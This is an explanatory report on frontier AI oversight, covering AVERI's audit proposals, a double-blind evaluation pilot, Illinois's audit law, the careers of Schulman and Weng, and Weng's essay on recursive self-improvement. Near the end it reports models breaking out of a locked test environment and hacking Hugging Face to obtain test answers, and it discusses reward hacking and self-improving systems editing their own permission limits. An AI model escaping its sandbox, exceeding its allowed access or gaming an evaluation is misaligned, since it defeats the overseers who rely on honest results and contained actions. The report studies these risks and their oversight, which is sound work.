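AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts credits for using their models, including from OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Brundage's argument for audits is meant to appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. If AI is an ordinary technology, it should get the same outside checks as other products. He told Kahn that independent laboratories test the batteries in a vacuum cleaner so that it won't catch fire. If AI is more dangerous than ordinary products, the case for outside checks is stronger.

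AVERI published its proposal on the day of the launch, in a paper whose 48 authors include Girish Sastry and Steven Adler, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the court brief. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and that they compare its practices with relevant standards. It recommends examining the whole company, because a test of one model can miss weak security or bad decision-making, and a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it.

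The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, with some outside testing but limited access. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and looks at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
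- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which Kahn describes as enough assurance for an international treaty.

The baseline is modest, because the leading companies already do something similar when they choose to. Making it routine would be the larger change, and at Level 2 auditors would start to rely much less on the company's own account.

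Any audit can also go out of date within days because companies keep changing their models, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting after the Enron scandal.

Whether auditors could be independent is harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warned that auditors who were given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would soon find it difficult to criticise their new friends. He also said that documents are little use to auditors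 who can't talk to staff.

In its paper, AVERI recommends staff interviews and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. An auditor who depends on a company's fees still has a reason to please it. Brundage has suggested a common fund paid for by the industry, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors.

### The first pilot

AVERI says it doesn't want to become an audit firm, but it runs pilots to show what is possible. On 27 August 2026, AVERI and its partners announced a double-blind test, in which the evaluator can't see the model and the company can't see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model.

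Normally either the evaluators or the company has to take a risk. If the evaluators send their questions to the company, it could train its next model on them and get a better score than it deserves. If the company hands over its model, someone could steal it.

In the pilot, both went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI used unreleased safety questions from MLCommons, a group that maintains AI benchmarks. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran.

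Some of the code was secret too, so software from the nonprofit OpenMined hid those sections but restricted them to a list of approved operations, none of which could send data out. This let AVERI approve code it couldn't read. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot fell short of the full design. MINT Research reports that running the model entirely on open-source components required too much engineering work. Some of Google's proprietary code therefore stayed in, and not all of it could be inspected or restricted in this way. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the proof that the enclave was running the right code, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip and had been on general release for over a year.

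AVERI took no payment for the work, and nobody published a safety score for the model. The pilot is therefore evidence that the method can work, but gives the public no new information about whether Gemini is safe. It also tested only one model, whereas AVERI argues in its paper that auditors need to look at the whole company.

### Audits become law in Illinois

Policy has moved faster. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have independent audits every year from 1 January 2028 and to publish a summary of each one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. New York's legislature had passed one, but it was dropped during negotiations in which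 the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

AVERI endorsed the law, but that doesn't show that AVERI caused it to pass, and the law is narrower than what Brundage wants. Under the law, auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. AVERI's paper also calls for them to judge companies' practices against the best in the industry.

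Under the law, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko found in September that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit. AVERI staff helped write an early standard, AEF-1, for the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would settle practical questions, such as when auditors should see information about how a company trains its models and whether they should have to read it on the company's premises.

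## Why did John Schulman and Lilian Weng leave, and where are they now?

Schulman and Weng were among OpenAI's most senior technical staff, and neither criticised the company when they left. Both later worked at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman is chief scientist. Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to design, train and evaluate better ones.

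### What they said in 2024

When Schulman announced his departure in early August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He planned to do this at Anthropic, the rival lab that Leike had joined in May. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quoted his note to colleagues, in which he wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." He said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and called his decision a personal one.

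Weng announced in November that her last day at OpenAI would be the 15th. After almost seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new", according to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She didn't say where she was going. At Safety Systems she had overseen the research behind the safeguards on OpenAI's models. She wrote that she was proud of the team and had "extremely high confidence" that it would keep thriving.

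The team continued, but with less independence. Weng's successor, Heidecke, also left when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The Next Web noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

### Were these safety resignations?

Fortune named Schulman in its article on Kokotajlo's count of departing AGI safety researchers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI loses another lead safety researcher, Lilian Weng* (2024) placed Weng's exit in a series of departures by safety researchers, policy researchers and executives, some of whom had accused the company of putting products ahead of safety.

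This is a fair description of their jobs, and OpenAI lost their experience whatever their reasons for leaving, but neither cited safety concerns. Leike, who also went to Anthropic, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, while Schulman said nearly the opposite.

People often write polite departure notes, so Schulman's and Weng's don't settle why they left. Still, OpenAI had stopped enforcing most of its non-disparagement agreements in May, which makes it less likely that a contract dictated what they wrote. Schulman also chose to raise the subject of support for alignment when he could have avoided it. Weng's public message is weaker evidence because the quoted parts don't discuss OpenAI's priorities.

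Schulman said he wanted to work with people "deeply engaged" with the topics that interested him most. OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team and Leike had moved to Anthropic, so Schulman may have thought he would find more of those people there. That would be a reason to prefer Anthropic even if he had no complaint about OpenAI's leaders.

### Schulman's next two moves

Schulman left Anthropic after five months. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported in February that he was going to a new company led by Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. The company had not yet announced a name or a clear product, but it was already hiring from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Character AI.

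Goldman's two sources knew about the move but not the reason for it, and Schulman didn't reply to a request for comment. His short stay is surprising because his note had presented Anthropic as the place to pursue alignment research. The note may still have been sincere, since he had also wanted hands-on work, which a small start-up could offer.

The start-up became Thinking Machines Lab, with Weng as one of its co-founders. Thinking Machines describes itself as a research and product company that wants to make AI systems easier to understand and customise. Its main products reflect that:

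- Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- Inkling is the company's first open-weight model. Because the weights are public, other people can run and modify it themselves.

The forecasting company Mantic is a Tinker customer. The most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined a general-purpose model with software that gathers relevant information. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic's researchers asked whether they could do better with a model trained specifically to forecast.

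Dina (2026) reports in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* that the company is also developing "interaction models", which Murati previewed in June 2026. They are meant to handle live conversation, including interruptions and gestures, so that people can correct the AI as it works instead of typing a request and waiting.

### Why Thinking Machines wants customers to train their own models

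Thinking Machines' mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, says the company wants to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". Its argument starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Much of what a chef or a shopkeeper knows is local, hard to write down and always changing, so a model that a lab trains once and then freezes can't contain it, however intelligent the model is.

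The company accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in fields such as chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and everyone can see the rules, but it thinks most work isn't like that. It also objects to judging progress by METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo used for his earlier forecasts, because it measures only what AI can do alone.

Thinking Machines applies the same reasoning to alignment. A few labs now choose the values of the models that everyone uses, and each lab uses its last model to help train the next, which passes on its traits. Thinking Machines thinks this gives too much power to whoever controls the lab, and would rather have many models with different owners and values.

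The company thinks prompts aren't enough for this because they change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. A central model whose core behaviour changed easily with prompts would be vulnerable to attack. The company therefore wants customers to be able to change the weights.

A customer who can train a model's values can also train away its safeguards. At OpenAI, Weng's team could work on safeguards for a model the company controlled, but a developer loses that control once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. Thinking Machines admits that the power to shape a model is also "the power to shape it for ill", and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users, but its statement doesn't explain how. The statement is also an argument for buying the company's products, although that doesn't make it wrong.

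### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with Schulman's name at the top of the list of signatories. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, including Dario Amodei, and OpenAI employed 330, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

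The statement's signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their one request, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

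They don't ask anyone to slow down now. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause. They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. This is much milder than the industry-wide pause Kokotajlo and his colleagues were calling for by November.

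The signatories want government help because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A slowdown would therefore need a way to check that every company complied.

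In a comment beside his signature, Schulman said the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A lab that believes it is alone in wanting the option to slow down has little reason to propose it, and a public list of names from rival labs helps show that people elsewhere want it too.

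Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. That could save time, but Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

Another signatory from Thinking Machines, Luke Drago, worried that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. That is a particular problem for a company that wants AI to be widely distributed. Any system for pacing development has to restrict somebody, and a handful of large labs would be easier to monitor than thousands of organisations training their own models. Drago signed anyway because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

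A week after the statement's release, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also called for clear, mandatory rules for AI, a request the statement did not include.

### Schulman on the limits of automated research

Schulman discussed the same subject in September on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel asked his guests to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Schulman's answer is therefore his best case for slow progress, not necessarily his forecast.

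He said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but research is then held up by the model's remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgment and an inability to check its own work. A model might write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. He also said that people repeatedly think a new model is AGI, then start to find it dumb after about a month. He thought it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen.

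This fits with his signing the statement, since someone can think that bottlenecks are preventing explosive progress today and still want a way to slow down if they disappear. It also fits the later estimate by Kokotajlo's group of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which was far below 100 times. The important uncertainty is how quickly models will overcome their remaining weaknesses.

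### Weng's return to OpenAI

Weng left Thinking Machines on 28 July, the day "Pacing the Frontier" came out, saying her health could no longer sustain the stress and workload. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was rehiring her. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that she had wanted a "more predictable" and "scoped" role. The article expressed doubt that work on recursive self-improvement would be calmer.

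By May, 13 of the start-up's 42 founding members had left, including three of the six co-founders, while Meta and OpenAI were offering huge pay packages. Weng's departure meant that at least four of the six co-founders had left in about a year and a half.

Weng's return makes it harder to see her 2024 exit as a protest, though she could have changed her mind about the company in the 20 months she was away.

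A spokesperson said Weng would lead a team that speeds up OpenAI's internal research as part of its work on recursive self-improvement, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *翁荔回归OpenAI领导递归自我改进研究，英伟达投资Ilya Sutskever的SSI* (2026). The article connected the job to an essay she had published on 4 July. The essay is a good guide to how she thinks about the problem, but she wrote it while still at Thinking Machines, so it isn't a plan for the new team.

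### How Weng expects AI to improve itself

*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly. The definition covers a model that rewrites its own weights and a model that improves the process for training and deploying models, which then produces a better successor. Weng doesn't expect the near-term version to begin with a model rewriting its weights.

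She expects it to begin with the "harness", the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and workflow and checks its results. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex depend on one. People used to improve harnesses by hand, often starting with the wording of the prompt. Researchers are now having models rewrite larger parts of the system, including the code that runs it. Weng thinks a mature harness could then let AI do the research needed to improve the models themselves.

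One example in her essay is Self-Harness, a system in which a model improves its own harness. The model runs a set of tasks and groups the failures by cause, because two tasks can both run out of time for different reasons. It then proposes small changes to fix the common failures. The system tests each change on these tasks and on others it has held back, and rejects any change that makes either set of results worse. Three models improved their scores on the held-back tasks this way, without any change to their weights.

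An earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer, went further by having a program improve itself. The program used a language model to improve solutions to problems, and its score was how much it helped across a range of tasks. In each round, it revised itself to raise that score. Average results rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Weng concludes that this kind of loop works only if the model is capable enough to make useful changes.

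In a system called Autodata, AI agents write training problems that a strong model can solve and a weak one can't. If only the weak model learns from these problems, Weng considers this closer to passing on the strong model's existing abilities than to self-improvement.

Weng's main safety concern is that a system able to edit its own harness could also edit the limits on what it may do. She wants permissions and security controls to stay outside the loop, where the model can't change them. She adds that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is still a problem.

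OpenAI had a serious example of both problems shortly before it rehired her. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the incident had made OpenAI pause its own model training, and that it might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.
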